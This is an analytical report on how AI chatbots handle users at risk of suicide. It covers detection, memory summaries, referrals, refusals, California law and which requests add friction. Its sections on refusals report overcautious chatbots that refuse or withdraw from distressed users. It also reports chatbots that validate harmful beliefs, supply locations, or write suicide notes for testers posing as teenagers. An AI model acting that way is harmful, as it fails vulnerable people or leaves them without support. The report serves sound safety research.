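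Recognising the risk did not guarantee a safe reply either. Grok 4.3 recognised it in 85% of conversations, but in 82.5% it behaved harmfully at least five times, for example by validating harmful beliefs. A company that improved only risk detection could therefore still have an unsafe assistant.

Simulations let researchers test every chatbot on the same crisis without putting anyone in danger. But simulated users show only the signs their designers thought of, while real people may hide their distress, give up or close the app. Expert reviewers approved the definitions that Liao and colleagues used, but that approval doesn't show whether the AI judge's verdicts on the conversations were right. Most importantly, both studies simulated only vulnerable users, so they can show how often a chatbot fails someone in trouble but not how often it would mistake an ordinary user for someone in crisis.

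### Remembering earlier distress

OpenAI has tried to make detection easier by giving ChatGPT more context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) explains that the company trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier messages. A separate model also writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about signs of serious danger that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. If someone says on Monday that they want to die and asks for a will on Thursday, such a note could move Thursday's request from the first column of the invented example to the second.

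In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The company did not publish the underlying rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests used conversations that imitated high-risk situations, so they don't show how often ChatGPT raises a false alarm.

OpenAI checked everyday chats and found that people had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring, but the hardest case is someone who was distressed last week and has an ordinary question today. Peart and colleagues tested the models without any memory of past conversations, so their results don't cover this case.

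Users also have less privacy when an assistant remembers their distress. In interviews for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people said they told chatbots things they would not tell another person, partly because the conversations felt private. The confidentiality laws that bind licensed clinicians do not cover chatbots. Several participants had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because they understood that Anthropic did not link sessions at the time, and others used temporary chats. If such people learn that an assistant keeps notes on their distress, they may say less or go elsewhere, leaving the assistant without the evidence the notes were meant to provide.

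OpenAI limits this drawback by keeping the summaries for a limited time and using them only for serious safety concerns, though its announcement does not say how long it keeps them. A suicidal crisis may pass in hours, but people who have attempted suicide remain at raised risk for months or years, so the right period isn't obvious. The summaries can also be wrong. In OpenAI's evaluations, they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a user who doesn't know that a summary exists can't correct it. Letting users read and delete the summaries would solve that problem, but someone planning a suicide could then delete the warning.

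### Asking instead of predicting

Clinicians face the same uncertainty, and official guidance in England now tells them not to use categories of low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment. Teismann and colleagues recommend asking what led to the crisis and what the person needs, then matching care to the thoughts and plans the person describes. After an Australian mental health service replaced risk categories with a similar approach, 35% fewer people returned after another suicide attempt, although that figure alone can't show that the new approach caused the drop.

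When a man asking for a will mentions that he can't see a future for himself, an assistant can similarly ask how he is and whether he is having thoughts of suicide. If he says yes, the assistant no longer has to guess. If he had shown no sign of distress, it would have little reason to treat him differently from anyone else making a will. This approach will miss people who say nothing, but no current detector could find them without also flagging far more people who are not in crisis. The question also takes someone who was never in danger only a few seconds to answer, provided the wording doesn't make them feel under suspicion.

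## What refusals and crisis referrals do to people who ask for help

When someone tells an assistant that they are thinking of suicide, its reply may affect whether they tell anyone else. A bridge barrier blocks one act without affecting whether people talk to others, whereas a refusal may end the only conversation someone is having about their wish to die.

Refusals differ in how much of the conversation they cut off. If the man goes on to ask about a medicine in his house, the assistant can decline that question and say nothing about what he said about suicide. It can decline and keep talking, perhaps by asking whether he is safe and who could come over. It can show a crisis referral, alone or as part of a longer reply. Or it can close the chat, so he has to start again or go elsewhere. All four can keep the method information from him, so the case for withholding it is no reason to prefer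 one over another. A company's choice between them depends on how the rest of the reply affects him.

### Company policies and California's law

In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz compared AI companies' published policies and found that most companies offered crisis resources but differed in what else they provided. OpenAI's approach combined empathy, grounding exercises (which turn a person's attention to their immediate surroundings) and directions to professional care. Anthropic used a classifier that triggered a crisis banner. Google's policy was to send users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when a message seemed very likely to concern suicide or self-harm. Meta gave developers a tool for blocking such content and let them decide whether to use it. xAI's chatbot reportedly showed crisis resources inconsistently, and DeepSeek had no published policy on the subject.

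Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to a person. Clinicians call this a warm handoff, in which they connect the patient to the next service themselves instead of passing on a number. The primer cites research in which warm handoffs worked better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A helpline number on a screen is much closer to an electronic referral. Partnership on AI's later summary, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, lists six types of response that companies are trying. It includes users who would rather talk to an AI than to a person among the unsolved problems.

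From January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish details of the protocol. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

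It is unclear how far the law covers general-purpose assistants. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, and it exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. An assistant that people use for spreadsheets and also confide in could meet that definition. However, an analysis of the bill written for the California Legislature distinguishes general-use models such as ChatGPT from products marketed as companions.

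The law also doesn't specify what a chatbot should do when someone declines the referral. From July 2027, companies must report how many referral notices they issued in the previous year, but not how many people contacted a service. They must also describe their protocols for prohibiting responses "about suicidal ideation or actions". A cautious lawyer could read that requirement as a reason to avoid the subject, which critics of chatbot liability fear.

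### When the user declines the referral

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in 2,550 scripted conversations. A simulated user began by expressing a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. The user declined each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times, with lines such as "I'd rather keep talking to you", and then changed the subject to medieval history.

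Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply, but the chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user refused it. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 persisted through 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five chatbots tested in two versions, the newer version persisted less. The average fell by about half for OpenAI's two pairs and by a small amount for the Claude and Gemini pairs.

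These six chatbots show how little persistence reveals about the rest of a reply:

| Chatbot | Still recommended help after ten refusals | Recommended help after the change of subject | Asked about safety | Advised keeping means out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 99% | 2% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 82% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66% | 89% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 83% | 97% | 65% |
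| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 34% | 98% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76% | 100% | 29% |

The first two columns give shares of conversations, and the last two give shares of the replies that followed a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but rarely asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending outside help almost immediately, but it asked about safety in every reply and usually recommended outside help again later. GPT-5.6 Luna combined most of these behaviors. The last column covers the advice closest to means restriction, and the models differ on it as widely as they do on persistence. The figures measure only whether the advice appeared, not whether it was specific enough to follow.

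The chatbots rarely asked users why they were declining help. Of 8,818 replies urging outside help, 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. Nearly half of the 8,818 came from the three most persistent chatbots, so those three strongly affect the overall rate. But even GLM 5.3, which asked most often, did so in 12% of its replies after a refusal. Someone may decline because they fear that the helpline will send the police, or because they think their problems aren't serious enough, and repeating the number doesn't address either reason.

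Nepal and colleagues caution that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, and that nobody has tested which approach leads more people to seek help. They think that dropping the subject after a user refuses once is hard to justify, but that repetition alone isn't enough either. Their simulated user had no history and never softened or explained a refusal, as a real person might. They tested the models through developer interfaces, so the companies' own apps may behave differently.

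The chatbots adjusted only partly to how serious the situation was. They kept recommending help through 1.26 more refusals when the user had stated an intention to act than when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. They also recommended help more often after the change of subject, in 68% of conversations compared with 40%. In clinical research, people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, so users are likely to refuse a referral in the cases where it matters most.

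### Withdrawal without an outright refusal

An assistant can also stop inviting a person to talk without refusing a request. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with an open model, OLMo-2-32b. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a previous suicide attempt, one per message. The clinicians marked whether each reply acknowledged the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek help, named a specific resource and invited further discussion.

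The model invited further discussion in only 14% of its 829 replies, and it did so less often as the disclosures accumulated. For a message about past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% at the end. The model acknowledged risk more often as the conversation went on, so a failure to recognize the danger doesn't explain the decline. But longer conversations always contained more risk factors, and without equally long harmless conversations for comparison, the researchers couldn't tell whether the decline was due to risk or length.

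Other models had a similar weakness in 2025. *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models* (Santos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same five criteria to single replies from six models and found that most showed empathy but few consistently kept the conversation open. Newer products seem more likely to keep it open. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue in more than 80% of their replies after a refusal, though the simulated user kept asking to go on talking, which made these offers more likely. Even so, the main question about these chatbots is now what they do while they stay in the conversation.

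Models may refuse outright to help people in distress partly because they are trained to refuse dangerous requests. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk and Refusal* that some of the internal features involved in refusing harmful instructions also help predict when a model will refuse someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. Experiments on two models suggested that these features contribute to such refusals. The experiments also suggest that the internal distinction between disclosures and harmful requests is less sharp in a model than for a clinician, though they don't show that a model mistakes a disclosure for a harmful request. Most of the eight models in the wider study rarely refused disclosures. The highest rate was 28%, for the small model Phi-4-mini on one set of social media posts.

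Reducing refusals didn't reliably make the replies safer. When Goel and colleagues told models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, the models that had often refused became more willing to engage, but some gave inaccurate information, such as irrelevant sources of help. Clinicians' guidance on how to acknowledge distress, check safety and connect the person with support worked much better. With it, the share of replies with at least one flagged problem fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had often refused generally did so less. An AI judge flagged the problems, and the study did not test how suicidal people responded to the replies. Still, the result suggests that companies should tell models how to respond well, instead of just discouraging them from refusing.

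### How people experience refusals

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who had used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Several users described refusals as a break in a relationship. One felt ashamed when the model told her she had raised something inappropriate. Another felt he was losing a friend. A third found the advice to see a doctor infantilising, because he already knew he could.

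Those reactions didn't always last. The man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. He also called himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. But another user worried about privacy because the 988 helpline had once checked her location, and she feared a call could bring the police to someone's door.

One interviewee switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused, and said Gemini could at least guide her somehow. This is a small, direct example of displacement between assistants, although her account doesn't show whether the second conversation helped or harmed her.

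The professionals favoured refusals more than the users did, and generally wanted the model to send people in crisis to human care. One acknowledged that giving only a crisis number could feel as if the AI were "hanging up on them". Another said that clients get upset when she has to report that they are in danger, but that she can then try to rebuild their trust. An assistant that closes the chat loses the chance to do that. The interviewees also suggested that a model could present a refusal as its own limitation, so that the user doesn't feel at fault, or ask which of two crisis services the person would rather use.

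These interviews show how a refusal can hurt, but not how often it harms someone who is suicidal. The sample was small and self-selected, and the scenarios Tang and colleagues showed participants came mainly from negative accounts online. Some refusals had nothing to do with suicide. One followed a remark about alcohol and ageing, and another followed a request for help with an angry letter. In the survey, participants rated the long-term effects of refusals as slightly better than the short-term ones (4.07 and 3.49 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful). But they were rating scenarios, so the scores don't measure what happened to anyone weeks later.

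### Whether people act on helpline messages

The best counts of how people respond to helpline messages come from search engines and websites. In 2019, a US campaign placed an advertisement for the national helpline beside Google searches related to suicide. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google showed the advertisement 16,505 times, which led to 664 clicks and 101 calls, or one call for every 163 showings. The same person may have seen it several times, and the call count leaves out anyone who called from Google's own helpline banner.

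People's responses also depended on what they were searching for. In a later Australian campaign, people clicked on 6.3% of the advertisements that appeared beside searches for help with suicidal thoughts. Google showed the advertisement 223 times beside searches about particular methods. Four people clicked, and none went on to use the website in any way the researchers counted. These numbers are small, but they fit the accounts of the British hospital patients who avoided help pages when they were searching for facts. A helpline message may therefore be least useful to people who ask about methods, whose requests an assistant has most reason to refuse.

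A Dutch trial tested a way to encourage reluctant people to contact a suicide prevention helpline. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the national helpline's website. About 70% of them have severe thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. For *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,222 people with severe thoughts who had said they were unlikely to make contact. The researchers asked everyone what was holding them back. Half then received a message addressing their reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The others received the usual general advice.

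The tailored message made no clear difference to immediate contact with the helpline. Among those who finished the trial, 33.1% of people who received the message used the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). However, those who received it said they were somewhat more likely to make contact later. The most common reason for not making contact was that their problems did not seem serious enough.

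Both groups used the link far more often than ordinary visitors open the contact page. Asking about the obstacle might have helped, but the trial can't show that because everyone answered the same question. The participants were volunteers, and those who finished had to choose between a button marked "helpline" and one marked "exit". More than a third dropped out, and if none of them used the link, the shares would be 20% and 24%. In 2019 Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues had found a more encouraging result in the app Koko, where users who received a similar message were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service.

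Publicity can also bring in more calls. *Breaking the silence suicide Prevention media campaign in Oregon* (Gould, 2024) reports that the national helpline received 2,488 calls from Oregon area codes in the 30 days after a campaign began, about 9% more than expected. Onie and colleagues cite reports that search-engine banners have raised calls by 10% in some cases. Helpline messages take little effort to show, so even a small response makes them worthwhile. But as with the telephones on bridges, the number of people who use a service isn't a measure of how many deaths it prevents.

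### The risks of leaving and of staying

None of these studies tracked whether suicidal people attempted suicide after an assistant refused their requests. The claim that disengagement harms people therefore rests on interviews and on research into human care. Judd and colleagues cite evidence that asking about suicide in clinical settings doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, and that treatments addressing suicide directly work better than those that avoid it. This is a good reason for an assistant not to treat the subject as forbidden, but it doesn't show that talking to an assistant has the same benefit, because trained people usually provided those treatments.

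Evidence on whether chatbot conversations themselves change suicidal thoughts is much weaker. Neither the Replika survey nor the case report on Gemini had a comparison group. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues reported that Therabot, a specialised therapy chatbot, reduced symptoms of depression in a randomised trial. But the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, and staff monitored the conversations, so it can't show how an unsupervised, general-purpose assistant affects someone in crisis.

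An assistant that stays in the conversation risks taking the place of a person who could do more. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (rank correlation −0.80). Gatekeeper training such as Question, Persuade, Refer instead teaches people to connect the person at risk with further help. The correlation covers only 17 chatbots, and the four Claude models are all at the same end of the range, so it may partly reflect one company's style.

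It is also uncertain how often chatbots displace human help. Nepal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Heo and others in which people's intentions to seek help from chatbots were largely unrelated to their intentions to seek it from other people. That is mildly reassuring, but intentions poorly predict what people do in a crisis. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees, who has a disability, said that losing ChatGPT would only leave her "more alone and more sad". She often had nobody else to turn to, whereas the young woman who confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist or parents had people who could have helped.

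Closing the chat is the hardest of the four responses to defend. Once the assistant has declined to give method information, closing the chat adds little protection and prevents the assistant from asking about safety or suggesting someone to call. The best argument for closing it is that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a chatbot that has begun to agree with a user's hopelessness may do more harm by continuing. A company that can't prevent this has a reason to end the conversation, but should first try to connect the person with someone else.

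An assistant that stays in the conversation can keep directing the person towards other people without repeating the same helpline number. If the man with the medicine says he won't call a helpline, it could ask what puts him off. If he is afraid the police will come, it could help him write to his brother instead, and ask a few minutes later whether his brother has replied. Gatekeeper training and the professionals' suggestions point towards this approach, but nobody has shown that it works when a chatbot uses it.

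A company could randomly assign users who decline a referral to receive either the referral again or a question about what is stopping them. The next day, researchers could ask those who consented whether they had contacted anyone and whether their suicidal thoughts had changed. Such a trial would be too small to detect a difference in deaths, and people in the most danger might not answer. But unlike California's count of referral notices, it would measure whether people got help.

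## Which kinds of help add or remove friction

An assistant that keeps talking with someone in distress still has to decide which of their requests to help with. The research on gas, medicine packs, bridges and waiting periods suggests four questions to ask about each kind of request:

1. Does the help shorten the path to a dangerous item or place? If it doesn't, the evidence on means restriction says little about it.
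2. How much slower is the nearest substitute? A refusal delays someone only by the time it takes to get the same help elsewhere.
3. How many other people would a restriction burden? Most people who make a crisis-adjacent request are not in crisis.
4. Is there a protective way to help? Sometimes the assistant can put distance between the person and the danger.

The answers below are rough judgements, and they describe each request before anyone has shown signs of distress:

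| Request | Shorter path to danger? | Nearest substitute | Other people burdened | Protective help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about methods | Yes | Search engine, with sifting | Nurses, students, novelists | Decline that part and keep talking |
| Finding places or goods | Sometimes | Map or shop website, in seconds | Nearly everyone who asks | Ask about any distress first |
| Purchases by an AI agent | Sometimes, by several steps | Buying it oneself, in minutes | Ordinary shoppers | Pause the order; buy a lockbox |
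| Farewell letters | No | Writing it oneself, or another assistant | Dying patients, soldiers, emigrants | Help write to someone who could come over |
| Wills and practical arrangements | No | Online template, in minutes | A very large number | Help, after asking about any distress |
| Fiction and role play | Only if it includes usable detail | Another assistant | Writers and students | Leave the method vague |
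| Medicine or firearm safety | Rarely | Pharmacist, leaflet or instructor | Patients, carers and gun owners | Answer, and include storage |
| Safe storage | No, it lengthens it | Clinician or pharmacist, perhaps days away | Families trying to prevent harm | Give the help |

Restricting most of these requests for everyone would be far too burdensome, so the response has to depend on what else the user has said. Even then, a question takes much less of people's time than a refusal. In the earlier invented example of requests for wills, a detector wrongly flagged about 55 people for each person in crisis it caught. If each of those 55 spends ten seconds answering a question, they lose about nine minutes in total. If the assistant refuses and each spends half an hour finding another template, they lose more than 27 hours.

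### Questions about methods

Someone at risk loses little when an assistant withholds information about suicide methods, but in 2025 the leading assistants did so inconsistently. Ryan McBain and colleagues asked clinicians to rate 30 questions about suicide by how risky a direct answer would be, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT directly answered the high-risk questions 78% of the time. It also reported that the chatbots often hesitated over questions from people looking for therapeutic help, and this hesitation adds friction to getting help.

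None of the three directly answered the questions that clinicians had put in the highest category, so the problem was direct answers to questions one level below. Some of those questions ask for facts that a public health student might need. The researchers also sent each question by itself, with no sign that the person asking was in distress, so a direct answer was not always bad.

Newer models do much better in simulated crises. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users in crisis and 77 model variants released from May 2024 to July 2026. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours, which more than 30 clinical experts helped define. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support much more often than GPT-4o and Gemini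 2.5 did.

Transluce's results don't show that McBain's 78% would be lower today, because its simulated users were in crisis and McBain's questions included no such context. Many of the 157 user profiles were also deliberately difficult cases, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. But Transluce based its simulations partly on anonymised patterns from real ChatGPT and Claude conversations, which makes them more realistic than scripts researchers invent.

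Many earlier tests reached models through developer interfaces, so they may have missed safeguards in the apps that most people use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Apart from banners showing crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. This is some evidence that Nepal and colleagues' results, which came from developer interfaces, also apply to the apps.

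Progress on referrals is less clear. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. Nepal and colleagues found a referral in every conversation, but their simulated user was open about the danger, which made the need for a referral easy to recognize.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public set of rules for how its models should behave, forbids them to encourage or enable self-harm. Neither developers nor users can override that rule. In the sample reply to a question about methods, the assistant declines, expresses concern, suggests a helpline and offers to keep listening. OpenAI uses the term "safe completion" for the general approach of refusing the unsafe part of a request and helping with the rest where possible.

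Another section still says the assistant "should never change or quit the conversation", which the parents' lawyers objected to in their complaint. This version dates from 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 about teenagers and several unrelated matters, but list no change to the self-harm rules for adults.

### Places, goods and purchases

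Nearly everybody who asks where to find a place or buy a household item has an ordinary reason. In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford tested what chatbots do when a user mentions losing a job and then asks about places that could matter to someone planning a suicide. Some answered the question and missed its possible connection to the job loss. Later that year, the Guardian tried a similar combination on an updated version of ChatGPT, which offered crisis resources but also supplied the locations.

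Losing a job is weak evidence that someone is suicidal, and people often put unrelated things in one message. The testers chose combinations that would alarm a human reader, so the results show that assistants can miss warning signs, but not how often this happens with real users. Still, asking about the lost job before answering delays a tourist by a few seconds and gives someone in trouble a chance to talk.

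OpenAI's rules include a very similar example, with an everyday purchase in place of a location. In the approved reply, the assistant expresses concern for the user's safety and suggests a professional or a helpline. OpenAI marks it as a violation if the assistant sympathises and then tells the user where to buy the item. The general rule is that the assistant should respond as it would to an open statement of suicidal intent whenever the context "strongly suggests a credible risk" to the user's life.

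Withholding the name of a shop causes almost no delay, because the person can find it with a search engine in seconds. Expressing concern may do more. But the approved reply assumes the person is suicidal, when they might just be packing up a home they can no longer afford. Asking how they are coping would allow for both possibilities.

In a section on illicit activity, OpenAI tells its models never to ask what a user intends as a way of deciding whether to comply. One argument for such a rule is that if saying "no" to a question about suicide immediately gets someone method details, people will quickly learn to say it. An assistant can avoid this by using the answer to decide what support to offer, and by continuing to withhold method details from someone who has shown other clear signs of danger, even if they answer "no".

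AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, can remove more friction than a search result does. An agent can find an item, compare sellers, fill in the delivery details and pay, so the user skips the steps at which they might have got distracted or changed their mind.

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agent pay with a saved card, and began rolling it out gradually to adult Pro subscribers in the United States. Before each payment, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. This step looks useful against mistakes and fraud, but someone who wants the item can complete it in seconds, and the announcement mentions no check for signs of crisis.

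Some of OpenAI's other rules reduce the danger without anyone having to recognise a crisis. OpenAI's commerce policies for ChatGPT bar firearms, ammunition and explosives, among other goods. This ban applies to everybody, like the limits on medicine packs. People can get round it by buying elsewhere, and it can't cover the many household items that are dangerous only to someone in crisis.

Since September 2025, the *Model Spec* has also told agents to prefer reversible actions and to disclose irreversible ones. A purchase usually counts as reversible because the shop will take the item back, but for a suicidal buyer the danger begins when the parcel arrives. An agent that noticed strong signs of crisis could hold the order, ask about the person's safety and offer to cancel any earlier order already on its way.

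OpenAI already accepts that a model should sometimes delay an ordinary task. In another of its examples, a user who has not slept for two nights and shows signs of mania asks for next-day flights. In the approved reply, the model suggests rest and talking to a professional or a loved one, and does not help with the flights. Extending this caution to purchases by someone who has spoken of suicide would be a small step.

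A pause works better if the person can't undo it during the crisis, so users might set one up in advance. Washington, Virginia and Utah let residents voluntarily join a list that bars them from buying a gun. Fredrick Vars and colleagues surveyed 200 psychiatric patients in Alabama and reported in 2017 that 46% said they would sign up for such a list, though few people have joined the real ones. An AI company could let users block certain purchases while they are well, and require a day's wait and a friend's agreement to lift the block. Users could still buy the items in a shop.

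### Farewell letters

A farewell letter is not a means of suicide, so any case for refusing to help with one has to rest on how writing it affects the person. They might rehearse the death in their mind as they write, or feel committed to going ahead once the letter is finished.

Writing a letter to the family could plausibly act as rehearsal for an attempt. In 2007 Emily Holmes and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had been depressed and suicidal, and all described detailed mental images from their worst moments. Some had pictured a future attempt, and some had pictured what would happen to other people after their death. Writing the letter could prompt images of the second kind. But the people interviewed had these images without writing anything, and the interviews can't show whether the images pushed them closer to an attempt.

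Clinicians treat a suicide note as a sign of commitment. On the Columbia scale, a standard interview about suicide risk, writing one counts as preparatory behaviour, as does giving away possessions. Aaron Beck's Suicide Intent Scale also includes questions about notes and final arrangements. In 2005 Louise Harriss and Keith Hawton found that patients who later died by suicide had scored higher on Beck's scale after an earlier episode of self-harm, although most patients with high scores did not die by suicide. A letter may reveal an intention that already exists, in which case an assistant that refused to draft it would hide the sign without weakening the intention.

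Research on ordinary goals may also be relevant. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests in 2006 and found that people who decided in advance when, where and how to act were considerably more likely to follow through. A schedule of final tasks might include those details, while a goodbye letter usually doesn't. If the concern is strengthening someone's commitment to suicide, an assistant should therefore be warier of helping them organise their last week than of editing a goodbye letter to their sister.

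Writing a suicide letter could also protect someone. Many suicidal people say that responsibility to their family keeps them alive, and someone who struggles over a letter to their children has to think about them for an hour. An assistant that produces the letter in ten seconds removes that hour, when somebody might also notice, as the mother in North Carolina did. None of this evidence isolates the effect of a letter, and only about a quarter to a third of people who die by suicide leave one, so most of them don't need to write one.

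AI models have been slower to stop helping with suicide notes than with suicide methods. In 2025, PBS carried an Associated Press report that researchers posing as teenagers had gotten ChatGPT to write suicide notes. Nearly half the time, the chatbot also gave them material they had not asked for. By August 2026, Transluce counted help with farewell notes among the "few remaining instances" in which recent models gave practical support for preparing to die.

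News coverage made the problem sound larger. Axios reported that most models were too willing to help with suicide-related creative writing, farewell notes and similar tasks even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Separating the behaviours helps reconcile the two accounts. Transluce describes recent models as still willing to write fiction that may concern the user's own suicide, but says they rarely give practical help with preparation. Both behaviours tend to happen when a model treats the user's situation as a task to complete.

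Axios also reported that models increasingly respond by urging the user to seek support and then, in the same reply, supplying what they asked for. This is an improvement on older systems, which more often supplied it without expressing concern. But a helpline number above a finished letter adds no friction, since the user can copy the letter and ignore the number.

When someone has shown signs of planning suicide, an assistant should decline to draft a goodbye letter and keep talking. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for withholding method information, and it would not justify a general ban on helping with such letters. Declining takes little from the person, who can still write the letter. The assistant could help more by asking who the letter is for and what the person most wants the recipient to know, then helping to write a message asking the recipient to come over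 tonight.

A ban on helping with goodbye letters would be cruel to people who aren't suicidal, such as dying patients writing to their children or soldiers leaving letters before a deployment. An assistant that responded to the word "goodbye" with a crisis script would also fail them, and they may not get another chance to write. In dignity therapy, a trained person helps someone near the end of life create a document for their family. A 2011 trial by Harvey Chochinov and colleagues found no significant difference in distress on its main measures, but patients who received dignity therapy were more likely than other patients to say that their care had helped them and would help their families.

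### Fiction and role play

An assistant that refuses to discuss suicide is of little use to novelists writing about it. The classifier behind Anthropic's crisis banner also flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. Novelists can scroll past the banner, so the burden is small, but the banner doesn't limit what the story contains.

A scene in which a character dies by suicide could include details that a reader could use, and a person at risk might ask for such a scene to get information that the assistant would otherwise withhold. The assistant can avoid both problems by keeping the method vague, as guidelines for journalists recommend. Few scenes need the practical details, so most novelists would lose nothing of value, and the assistant wouldn't have to decide whether the person asking is really a novelist.

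A story might also be about the user. Transluce calls this a grey area, and half of the 14 behaviours it scored were exploratory, with effects on people in crisis that researchers understand less well. Its chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios about a friend who shared suicide fiction that Claude had been writing, which included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. It isn't clear from the anecdote whether the friend was in danger. But when the survivors in a story are real people in the user's life, the fiction comes close to the mental images that Holmes's patients described.

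If a story's narrator has the same job, divorce and brother as the user, an assistant could step out of the story for a moment, mention the resemblance and ask how much of the story is about them. A novelist drawing on their own life can answer and carry on. This is harder in role play, because the assistant is speaking as a character and the user may be speaking as themselves, so the assistant has to make any break in character unmistakable.

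Since December 2025, OpenAI has had a stricter rule for users aged 13 to 17, which requires ChatGPT to refuse immersive role play about self-harm and to refuse to help them conceal harm. The rule will turn away some teenagers who only want to write something dark, but they can still write a story without acting it out. Immersion makes it hard to tell a character's wishes from the user's.

### Medicines, firearms and safe storage

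Refusing to explain how to use or store something safely can increase the danger. A patient who can't find out whether two medicines are safe together may take both. Under OpenAI's rules, people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and models should give medical information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals.

If a daughter asks which of her father's tablets to lock away, the assistant can suggest locking up every medicine in the house. This protects her father better than locking up only those on a list, since she can't always predict which ones he will find, and it avoids ranking the medicines by danger. The assistant could also suggest returning unused medicines to a pharmacy and asking the pharmacist whether they can supply smaller amounts at a time. None of this advice would help someone who had made up the story to find a method.

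A woman worried about her husband's gun needs similar help. The assistant could ask whether he would let a relative keep it for a few months, or whether a local gun shop or police station offers storage. Rules on handing over a gun differ between US states, so the assistant should tell her to check them before anybody moves the gun. It could also help her work out how to raise the subject with him, which may be the hardest part.

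The nurse who asks for a maximum daily dose is a harder case, because the same figure could matter to someone planning an overdose. But medicine leaflets print it, so people can often find it in the box, and a great many patients and carers need it. If the nurse shows no sign of distress, the assistant should answer. If the nurse has just said they want to die, the assistant should withhold the figure, ask about their safety and direct any urgent medical question to a pharmacist, poisons line or emergency service.

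Requests to undo safe storage deserve as much attention as requests to arrange it. Most people who want to open a locked cabinet have lost the key. But if the user said last week that a friend had locked something away to keep them safe, helping them open it would remove that protection. The assistant could suggest calling the friend instead.

A much simpler digital tool, the website *Lock to Live*, helps people at risk of suicide choose how to store firearms and medicines. In 2020 Marian Betz and colleagues reported a pilot randomised trial among about 50 suicidal adults, who generally found the website acceptable. The trial was too small to show whether it prevented attempts, but it suggests that people will accept this help from a website. The trials of means-safety counselling provide better evidence that storage habits can change.

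Unlike a fixed website, an assistant can respond when a man says that his brother lives too far away, suggest a neighbour, and draft the text message. It can also go wrong in more ways than a fixed website, for example by drifting into comparing dangerous items.

Companies seem to give safe storage less attention than helplines. In the *Model Spec*, the two sample replies to people who openly mention suicide express sympathy and suggest contacting a helpline and someone they trust. Neither asks whether the person has something dangerous nearby or offers to help put it out of reach. Some of the models Nepal and colleagues tested already go further than these examples.

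Nepal and colleagues scored advice about keeping means out of reach, but the five criteria used by Judd and colleagues and Santos and colleagues don't cover it. A model could therefore meet all five without ever asking about means the user has at hand. Since companies tend to improve what evaluators measure, adding a criterion for access to means would be an easy way to get more of this help.

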